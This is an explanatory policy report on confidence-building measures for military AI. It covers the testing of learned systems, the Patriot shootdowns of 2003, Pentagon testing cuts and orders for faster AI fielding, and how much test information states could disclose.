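# Sharing Information About the Testing of Military AI as a Confidence-Building Measure

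## What are confidence-building measures, and what does testing a military AI system involve?

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust or the risk of accidental conflict by sharing information, keeping in contact or agreeing on conduct. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and advance notice of a military exercise. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines such measures by their purpose, which is to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, lower military tension and build trust between countries. They became a recognised tool of diplomacy during the Cold War. In recent years, governments and researchers have begun to ask whether they could also lower the risks of military artificial intelligence (AI), including the risk that a state fields an AI system without knowing how often, or in what circumstances,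 it fails.

Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote on the theory of confidence-building measures in the 1990s, sorted them into four kinds. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, uses her list. The first kind is information and communication. In 1990, for example, the states of Europe and North America agreed to send one another a list every December of their army and air force units, with the location and main weapons of each. The second is inspection and observation. In Stockholm in 1986, the same group of states agreed that any of them could demand to inspect military activity on another's territory, up to three times a year per country, and that the host could not refuse. The third is rules of conduct. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures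 to curb harassment, such as mock attacks, between their ships. The fourth is limits on states' own operations. The parties to the 1990 agreement, for instance, ruled out more than one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks within two calendar years. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses three broader categories, transparency, cooperation and constraint, and observes that states in multilateral talks have promoted constraints less often than the other two.

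The modern history of confidence-building measures starts with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within a year, Washington and Moscow signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) at Geneva on 20 June, agreeing to set up a direct link for emergencies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, this hotline was meant to speed up communication and prevent an accidental nuclear war. The general concept came later, with the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states concluded in 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, credits neutral and non-aligned countries with getting the idea adopted, and reports that neither superpower was enthusiastic about it. The Helsinki states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, and let the host decide whether to invite observers.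 At Stockholm they made notice compulsory, doubled it to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Under the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), they also agreed to exchange military budgets and plans for deploying major weapons, show visitors around an air base, and answer within 48 hours when another state asked about an unusual military activity.

None of this was arms control in the strict sense, which means agreements to forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A confidence-building measure leaves the arsenal as it is. Darilek stresses that the aim at Helsinki was to make military activity more open and predictable, not to cut or cap anyone's forces. The distinction is less clear when states limit their operations, since a ban on very large exercises constrains what an army does, though not its size.

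States may attach verification, a means of checking another party's claim without relying on its word, to a confidence-building measure, but they need not. The Helsinki measures had none. A government that received a notification had only the sender's word and whatever its own intelligence services could see. Critics objected at the time that a notified exercise, even one with invited observers, could serve as cover for a surprise attack, and the compulsory inspections of 1986 were partly a response. Darilek even suggests that passing information by agreement can matter more than the details, because neighbours would have found out about the exercises anyway. This reasoning applies poorly to software, because outsiders cannot watch a laboratory's test programme as they can watch 25,000 soldiers move across a plain.

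### Testing a drone that recognises vehicles

Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and fails, and judging from those measurements whether it is fit for its intended use. Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone that picks out vehicles in its camera image and labels each one as a tank, a rocket launcher, a lorry or a civilian car. An operator on the ground uses the labels to decide what to report or attack. A machine-learning model produces the labels. Developers train the model on a great many labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until most of its answers are right, rather than writing rules for telling a launcher from a lorry. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers. Such a drone would go through the stages in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*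 (2025), a manual for American government test teams.

Testing starts with the model alone, on a laboratory computer. The developers divide their photographs into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the developers use the validation set to adjust the training. They keep the test set aside until the end, because a model can score well on pictures it was trained on by memorising them. Say the test set contains 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a rocket launcher, and the model labels 150 pictures "launcher" and is right about 90 of them. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it found, is 90/100, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its launcher labels that are correct, is 90/150, or 60 per cent. Its accuracy on the question "launcher or not?" is 99.3 per cent, because it was also right about 9,840 pictures without a launcher. A state that disclosed only the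 accuracy would be telling the truth, but it would make a drone using this model look more reliable than it is, since four in ten of its launcher alerts would be false. The Department of Defense notes that which figure matters most depends on the mission.

The held-out pictures must also differ from the training pictures by a suitable amount. If the two sets are too similar, testers learn little from a good score about how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, and if they are too different, the model fails and testers learn little from the failure. Researchers are still studying how to measure this similarity.

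Next, engineers integrate the model into the drone, where it has to run on a small processor alongside the flight and radio software, using images from a vibrating camera. They can do this in steps, first in a purely digital simulation, then with some real hardware connected to the simulation, then in a prototype, and finally in something close to the production aircraft. Parts that worked separately may behave unexpectedly together. A dirty lens or a new lightweight component can be enough to make the model mislabel images. If the fault lies in the model, the developers may have to retrain it and repeat the laboratory tests. Testers at this stage also examine reliability, which is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions, and with AI most of the difficulty comes from the conditions.

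A drone that finds nine launchers in ten may be useful or dangerous, depending on how its operator uses the labels. The Department of Defense therefore wants trials with representative soldiers and warns against using engineers, contractors or unusually skilled crews instead. Testers compare how much the soldiers rely on the drone with how well it performs. Soldiers who trust it too little will ignore good warnings, and those who trust it too much stop checking the picture themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. The trials should include periods of heavy workload and establish whether operators know the drone's limits, notice when it goes wrong and can stop it. These questions matter most in a sensitive role, meaning a use in which an error could kill unlawfully, escalate a crisis or affect nuclear forces.

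Testers then run trials in realistic operating conditions, which include the places, targets, weather, data and enemy action the system has to handle. For the drone, that might mean mud, smoke, dusk, vehicles under netting, a jammed radio and an opposing team that tries to fool it. The Department would like some of this realism much earlier, during development, because a model is likely to behave quite differently in the field than in a laboratory. Such trials take time, money and staff, and AI systems require more of all three because testers must cover a wider range of conditions and repeat the work more often.

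An army can shrink or disband the test team for much conventional equipment once it is in service. The drone needs its test team for longer because its performance can drift, for example when the enemy repaints its trucks, the unit moves from steppe to forest, or a software update alters the colours in the camera image. The Department advises fielding such systems in phases, continuing to measure their performance in use, and setting in advance the level of performance at which somebody must intervene.

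### Why learned systems are hard to test

Engineers test an aeroplane at a limited number of speeds and altitudes and infer how it will behave in between. They can do so because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and because they know from physics where it doesn't, for instance near the speed of sound. Testers of learned models have no comparable theory. A small change in the input can flip the output, and failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of concentrated at its edges. The Department of Defense cautions that standard statistical test plans, which assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, tend to overstate how predictable a learned model is.

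Behaviour also changes when conditions differ from the training data. A model trained to recognise tanks from summer photographs may have learned to rely on the green fields behind them, and a test set from the same summer would not reveal the mistake. More data would help, but Horowitz and Scharre point out in their CNAS paper that it may not exist for some military tasks, above all early warning of rare events such as a nuclear attack.

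Testers cannot solve this problem by testing every case. Ten conditions for the drone, such as light, height, season and background, with five settings each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and each combination covers countless different images. Sampling helps up to a point. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent use, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below some small value *p*₀, testers need about 3/*p*₀ trials without a failure, or about 30,000 trials for a failure rate of one in 10,000. Even then, the calculation holds only if the trials resemble a random draw from the conditions of actual use, which testers cannot arrange for a war that has not happened.

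An enemy makes the results of random trials even less reliable than bad weather does, because an enemy looks for the drone's weak spots. If a certain pattern of netting makes the drone mistake a launcher for a lorry, every launcher may soon carry it, and a failure that occurred once in 10,000 random trials could then occur on every flight. This is why the Department of Defense expects testers to characterise worst-case performance separately from average performance. Testers have to search for the worst cases, using the result of each attempt to fool the system to design the next. Mathematical methods can put a bound on a trained model's worst errors, but only in some cases. Attackers may also tamper with the training data beforehand, or query a system repeatedly until they can reconstruct sensitive information from its answers.

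Each update also calls for new tests, because test results describe only one version of a model. Retraining on new pictures from the front may improve the drone's performance on those pictures and worsen it on others. In a short web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the US Department of Defense's testing office calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and argues for an iterative approach that continues after fielding. If states share test scores, those from January may describe a model that soldiers no longer use in June. An account of how the army retests after each change would go out of date more slowly.

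Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, present further testing difficulties. The drone's model can only choose from a few labels, each of which is right or wrong, but a language model that summarises intelligence reports for a headquarters can produce any text. Two different summaries may both be acceptable, while a third could be accurate in every sentence but omit the one report that mattered, so testers have no single correct answer to compare the output with. They can partly address this by checking how outputs relate to one another. For example, replacing a word in the input with a synonym should not change the output.

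That check is also relevant to a second problem, which is that a model's output depends on the prompt, the written request a user gives it. Different officers will phrase the same request differently, and a test with one phrasing is weak evidence of how the model will respond to others. People also use these models for tasks that nobody trained the models to do. According to the Department of Defense, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. A tester may therefore have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, in addition to how well it does the one the army bought it for. In February 2025 the Department judged that the testing of generative AI was still at an early stage as a discipline, and it left fuller treatment of the subject to later editions of its guidebook.

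### The proposal

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe two measures that would apply confidence-building, a Cold War tool, to the testing of military AI. One is testing transparency, in which a state tells other states or the public how it tests military AI but withholds the technical details of what its systems can do. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with US practice on legal weapons reviews, in which a state examines for itself whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. The United States encourages other countries to hold stringent reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. A state could adopt testing transparency alone or together with others.

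The other measure is coordination on AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm. This coordination would involve civilian scientists and no explicit military action. Horowitz and Scharre cite as precedent the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, a joint space flight that the United States and the Soviet Union meant to promote cooperation between their civilian scientists. They offered both measures as preliminary ideas for study and did not specifically advocate either.

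## Do militaries put AI into service before it has been shown to be reliable?

Horowitz and Scharre proposed these measures partly because they expected rivalry to damage testing. In their CNAS paper, they argue that a state may cut testing short if it fears that a rival will field an AI capability first. The rival may do the same, and both may end up fielding systems that nobody has shown to be reliable. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety. They distinguish it from an arms race because military spending on AI was still modest in 2021 and adoption looked fairly routine.

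They supported the claim mainly by analogy. Pressure to beat competitors to market seems to have increased the risk of accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. Competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. These analogies are loose, and the German example is more about bad investment than skipped testing. Direct evidence would have to show that a military reduced its testing because of a rival's progress, and that the system it fielded was less reliable as a result. Haste alone would not be enough, because armies also hurry to save money or to meet a threat already killing their soldiers.

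### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. It classifies what its radar detects by criteria that people programmed into it, whereas the reconnaissance drone depends on machine learning. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

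The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The board also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, which its programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications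 equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, and Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how it was hit. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before any missile was fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead. The improvised safeguard failed because the officer either did not know how it interacted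 with the automation or forgot under pressure.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same campaign a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The task force attributed the friendly-fire incidents to poor electronic identification, weak data links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operating procedures that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. There were some 41,000 coalition sorties and only those nine missiles, and about 60 Patriot units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system misidentified one in a million, three million observations would produce three errors on average. Testers would need about three million trials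 without an error to show that the rate was even that low.

Testing had found part of the problem. Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed two decades of assessments for the laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the Army did not tell crews about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but its testers never checked whether they could. When tests revealed human performance problems, officials tended to dismiss them as training matters to deal with later, and mostly never dealt with them. A Defense Science Board task force similarly found that electronic identification had performed badly in many exercises, and was "puzzled"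 that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the other inquiries support his main point. The Royal Air Force board noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the Defense Science Board found that operators had been trained to trust the software. The British board estimated that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to act, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds.

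None of these inquiries blames competition with a rival. Hawley blames complacency: after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army relied more on the automatic mode while giving its crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. The Cold War had some influence on the design, since engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping the first salvo of a nuclear war, and kept it partly for Cold War emergencies. But that does not show that the Army cut tests to compete with the Soviet Union. Hawley reports that when the Army tried out new Patriot software a few years after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, similar errors were still far too frequent, yet the request to release the software mostly ignored the human side of the results.

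The Patriot case complicates the proposal to share information about testing. In 2002 the United States could truthfully have told other governments that it had put Patriot through repeated operational tests, but they would not have learned from this whether the Army had acted on the results.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The armed services test their own new weapons, and an independent Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees those tests and judges the results. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop redundant functions and any that the law did not require. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order would leave the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 126 authorised civilian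 posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the consequences. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial and uneven recovery, to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The cyber programme went from ten posts to five and back to nine, while land warfare fell from 19 to four and regained only one. DOT&E also closed two directorates. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), one of them had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, a category that would ordinarily include AI.

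The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Not all of this was due to the cuts, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight. More worryingly, in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for buying weapons, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The officials who assess individual weapons told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. They also said that they now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields.

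GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. As Military Times points out, GAO identified a risk but no case of a faulty system reaching troops. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a more reassuring account of the same year. In it, the acting director wrote that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. Congress had asked DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

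Hegseth said the cuts would improve efficiency, save $300 million a year and help get the best systems to troops quickly. He named no rival in the passages of the order that the press quoted. In a speech that November on wider changes to weapons buying, he was blunter: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, since soldiers can die while a weapon they need is still being tested. But it holds only if the untested weapon works well enough to lower the risk in the field, which is what testing is meant to determine.

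Slow testing can also be a management problem that has little to do with the number of tests. In a separate review of weapons testing policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help to plan acquisitions, that testing proceed in repeated rounds, and that users give their views throughout. The Department of Defense accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Testers who join a programme late will find its faults late, when repairs cost more and testing seems to be causing the delay.

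### Orders to field AI faster

Competition is much more obvious in the orders on AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", he wrote, "and therefore speed wins." He told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its makers and users intend). He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they hold back rapid experimentation and fielding, and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing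 as "operational risks".

He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Thirty days is a short time for the testing that a sensitive role requires. An evaluator would have to complete 1,000 trials a day to reach the 30,000 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate of one in 10,000. Computers can easily run that many prompts, but people would still have to judge many of the answers. Trials with soldiers under realistic conditions take even longer, and the next model might be out before they end.

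How much this matters depends on what the AI is used for. One of the memo's seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, offers chat models to three million military and civilian staff. Many of them will use the models for drafting and searching, where a mistake usually does little harm. Another project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The 30-day goal covers both projects. Hegseth also asked for monthly reports on deployment speed and for measures of usage and mission impact. The memo contains no comparable demand for failure rates, though officials may collect them under other rules.

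Five months later President Trump issued a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That is a fair description of its emphasis, and the order does cite competitors who use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But the order also requires agencies to test and evaluate the AI they adopt and to ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable. The President gave the Secretary of War and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and asked for plans for an AI test range. He also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, be updated within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The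 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a gap here because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Without a settled definition, officials may dispute which systems the policy's safeguards cover.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, by a fellow in AI safety policy, argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. The memo is advocacy, and its author wanted more funding for such work. But it cites a trial that failed in the opposite way from Patriot. In the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI agents flew in simulated air combat, and expert test pilots could override them. The pilots often intervened too early because they distrusted the agents'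 unfamiliar tactics. Trials with representative users are meant to reveal this kind of distrust.

Presidential and departmental orders also limit what an AI developer can forbid. Hegseth directed officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, and to choose models free of usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially alter it without government approval. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that agencies are also to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with the policy. These terms are understandable, since a commander cannot rely on a tool that a supplier may switch off, but they also remove a check on reliability.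 A developer may know better than the military where its model fails, yet it can only warn against a lawful use or decline to sell.

The pace did not slow later in the year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners set deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

These orders are the best evidence for the claim that rivalry shortens testing. In them, Defence Secretary Hegseth described a race, inferred that speed decides it, and named testing among the obstacles. But officials often invoke a rival to push through reforms they want anyway, and Hegseth had been cutting the test office on grounds of efficiency eight months earlier. The orders also show only what the department intends to do, not that a particular model entered a sensitive role after too little testing or then failed there.

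### What Chinese military writers have said

If the race to the bottom is real, it should also affect China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 were by authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and 16 were by engineers or researchers in the defence industry. Most of the others were by academics at civilian universities or authors with no stated affiliation.

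These authors expected AI to give China a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, and many worried that the PLA was behind. American officials, as Bresnick notes, worry about falling behind China. Both sides therefore have the fear that Horowitz and Scharre thought would lead to shortcuts. Yet many of the Chinese authors had misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy AI in war, because it might strike friendly forces, kill civilians, start or escalate a conflict, or perform poorly in combat. Some considered the PLA's standards and its testing and evaluation practices too weak.

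It is hard to say how far this reflects the PLA itself. Bresnick does not claim that the authors had influence, and some probably had no access to information about sensitive systems. Because criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, he counted recommendations for improvement as signs of a perceived weakness. This is reasonable but may overcount the weaknesses they perceived. The articles also predate the wide use of large language models, and opinions may have changed since. They are evidence that Chinese specialists saw the problem of unreliable AI, but not that the PLA fielded such systems to keep up with Washington or held any back.

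### Why militaries might test anyway

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that armies have their own reasons to test. A weapon that fails in battle is useless to the army that bought it and may kill that army's own soldiers. Military bureaucracies have a strong interest in fielding robust, secure equipment, and their existing procedures might work for AI with some adaptation. On this view, a state does not need a rival's reassurance before it tests, because failing to test would harm the state itself. The Chinese articles and the testing provisions in NSPM-11 fit this view.

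Faster fielding may also be the right choice. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance that Hegseth issued in November 2026 to shorten the Pentagon's long approvals for weapons that can stop drones. An army under drone attack may be better off with a defence that works two times in three than with none, provided that its errors do not endanger friendly aircraft or civilians. Responding to an enemy's weapons is a different reason for haste from fearing that a rival will field its own AI first, but an observer who knew only how many months the testing lasted could not tell which reason applied.

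The self-interest argument has limits, however. Horowitz and Scharre add that militaries arguably worry less about accidents than about falling behind, since accidents are routine in military life, even in training. An army also has most reason to look for failures that would make it lose a battle. Patriot's testers and developers gave far more attention to hardware and software than to the people operating them, and the system did stop the Iraqi missiles. Other harms fall partly on outsiders, such as civilians near a target or a neighbouring state that mistakes a malfunction for an attack, so the army that owns the system has less reason to pay for tests that would prevent these harms. Formal models of racing can be used to study how a state's choice then depends on what it believes about its rival's testing.

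Militaries can correct some AI mistakes through regular use, but not others. An army that flies reconnaissance drones every day will soon notice if they keep mistaking lorries for launchers. It is much less likely to discover a fault in a system that watches for a nuclear attack, because years may pass before an event exposes the fault, and that event could be a false alarm in a crisis.

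## What could a state reveal about its testing without revealing what its systems can do?

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states be open about how they test but not about what their systems can do. The idea was partly an older one. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a study of openness and secrecy in military AI, describes a 2015 proposal by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that states exchange information on their procedures for deploying weapons and on the kind of human control in each system. Horowitz and Scharre applied the principle to testing, with American legal weapons reviews as their model.

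### The precedent of legal weapons reviews

The United States does not release its legal reviews of specific weapons, but it publishes the rules for them, including a 2019 Army regulation that Horowitz and Scharre cite. A foreign government can therefore find out that the US Army must review the legality of a new missile, but not what the Army's lawyers wrote about it. Horowitz and Scharre thought the United States was more likely to accept this kind of openness about testing than anything more intrusive. They also thought that countries hoping to learn from the American military might join in.

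This argument concerns what officials would accept. Horowitz and Scharre did not show that the American reviews have reassured anyone, and testing differs from legal review in ways that make a bare announcement less informative. Lawyers in different countries apply much the same international law, so a foreign government knows roughly what a legal review assesses. But there is no common standard for how often a drone may mistake a car for a rocket launcher, so an army that announces only that it tests its drones does not reveal what standard they must meet. A legal review also usually remains valid while the weapon and its intended use stay the same, whereas developers may change a learned model every few weeks.

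Legal review and testing overlap. A lawyer cannot judge whether soldiers may rely on a drone to tell military vehicles from civilian ones without knowing how often it confuses them. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that testing can help American forces use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. If so, a state that claims to hold strict legal reviews of machine-learning systems also implies that it tests them well enough for its lawyers to judge them.

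### Six levels of disclosure

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own people understand how a system works, from external transparency, which is openness towards other states or the public. Militaries find internal transparency much easier to promise. But a state that publishes its internal procedures has already provided some external transparency, and it can choose how much to disclose. The table below lists six levels of disclosure, each with a statement an army might make about the reconnaissance drone that recognises vehicles. The statements and their figures are invented.

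| Disclosure level | What the army might say |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy and doctrine | "We test every drone that recognises targets before it enters service, and again after each update to its model." |
| 2. Who tests, and who can stop a deployment | "The Army Test Centre runs the trials. Its director does not answer to the office that buys drones, and can stop a drone from entering service." |
| 3. Criteria for rigour and severity | "If the drone labels a civilian vehicle as a military one, we count a severe failure. Testers must show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens on fewer than one flight in 100." |
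| 4. Number and kinds of tests | "The drone made 299 flights in its final trials, all with ordinary soldiers operating it. A third took place at dusk, and on 60 of them an opposing team tried to fool it." |
| 5. Pooled results | "Last year we tested 14 systems that use AI. Five failed at the first attempt, and we cancelled two of those." |
| 6. Results for a named system | "This drone found 94 per cent of rocket launchers in the open by day, 71 per cent at dusk and 38 per cent under netting." |

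A neighbouring state that reads only the policy learns that the army has accepted a duty to test, but not whether it carries out that duty. An enemy learns almost nothing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is a real example that also covers the second level, since it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon cleared it for public release, and it took effect on 9 December 2024. Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E, the office that had issued the manual, and a foreign government relying only on the manual would not have known about them.

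A state would reveal more about its testing by naming the testers and whoever can overrule the buyers. Testers of the Patriot missile system found errors that the Army never fully fixed, so an outsider would have wanted to know who could refuse to field it. Staff numbers matter too, because an office cannot use its power to stop a deployment if it has nobody to examine the programme. An adversary would learn which office to spy on, but little about what the systems can do.

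Once an army publishes its criteria, other states can compare its standards with their own. They might notice, for instance, that it treats losing a drone as severe but not mislabelling a civilian car. An enemy can also work out roughly how well the drone performs. If a drone must find nine launchers in ten to pass, it may miss up to one in ten. But the enemy cannot do much with that figure without knowing which launchers the drone will miss.

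Publishing the number and kinds of tests is riskier than it looks, because the test conditions suggest what kind of war the army expects to fight. If 200 of the 299 flights took place over snow-covered forest, a northern neighbour will suspect that the army is preparing to fight it. Marijan cites the scholar Jon Lindsay, who observes that adversaries have reason to push a conflict in directions for which nobody has trained the AI, and gaps in a published list of tests would make such directions easier to find.

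Pooled results can be safer to share than a list of test conditions, even though they come higher on the scale. If an army reports that five of its 14 systems failed testing and that it cancelled two of them, it shows that failing has consequences without revealing which systems are weak or under what conditions. The pool must be large enough to hide each system's result. Suppose an army reports an average failure rate of 3 per cent across four systems, and a year later, having added only the drone, reports 5 per cent across five. If the other four rates have not changed, the drone's rate is 5 × 5 − 4 × 3, or 13 per cent.

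Test results for a named system are the most direct evidence of its reliability, at least until its next update. They also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. An enemy who read that a drone finds only 38 per cent of launchers under netting, for example, would use more netting. Marijan adds that too much openness about how a system functions could show attackers how to poison its data or interfere with its operation.

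An army can also adjust what it shares to suit the audience. Horowitz and Scharre point out that in private talks, militaries can address each other alone, ask questions and worry less about saving face. An ally may need test results that would be reckless to publish. For example, British crews flying past American Patriot batteries in 2003 clearly could have used test results on misidentified targets. Marijan, though, finds it unclear how willing even allies are to share such information.

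### What 299 flights without a failure show

The criterion in the table, fewer than one severe failure in 100 flights with 95 per cent confidence, translates into a definite number of flights. If the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. Testers need a series long enough that a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through it cleanly:

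0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Testers need 299 flights without a failure to support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 1 per cent. To support a rate below 0.1 per cent, they need ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. The 95 per cent means that a drone which fails once in 100 flights would pass the 299-flight test less than one time in 20.

If the drone fails even one of the 299 flights, it has not met the standard. Testers who want to allow for a single failure have to plan 473 flights from the start. So if an army has published the criterion, reports a series of 299 flights and then puts the drone into service, readers can infer that there were no failures. That does little harm, since the enemy still does not know when the drone fails.

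A large number of trials is a sign of rigour because trials are expensive. An army that only wanted to look careful would hesitate to pay for 2,995 flights. But even a truthfully reported number can mislead in several ways.

A state could make its results look better than they are by repeating the test series until one comes out clean. A drone that fails on 1 per cent of its flights has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each series, so after 14 series it is slightly more likely than not to have passed at least once. An honest report would cover every series and restart the count whenever developers change the model. A state could also count flights as separate trials when they are not independent. For example, an army might fly ten outings and make about 30 passes on each, over the same vehicles in the same light. In the worst case, all the passes on an outing succeed or fail together,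 so the army has only ten trials. Ten clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

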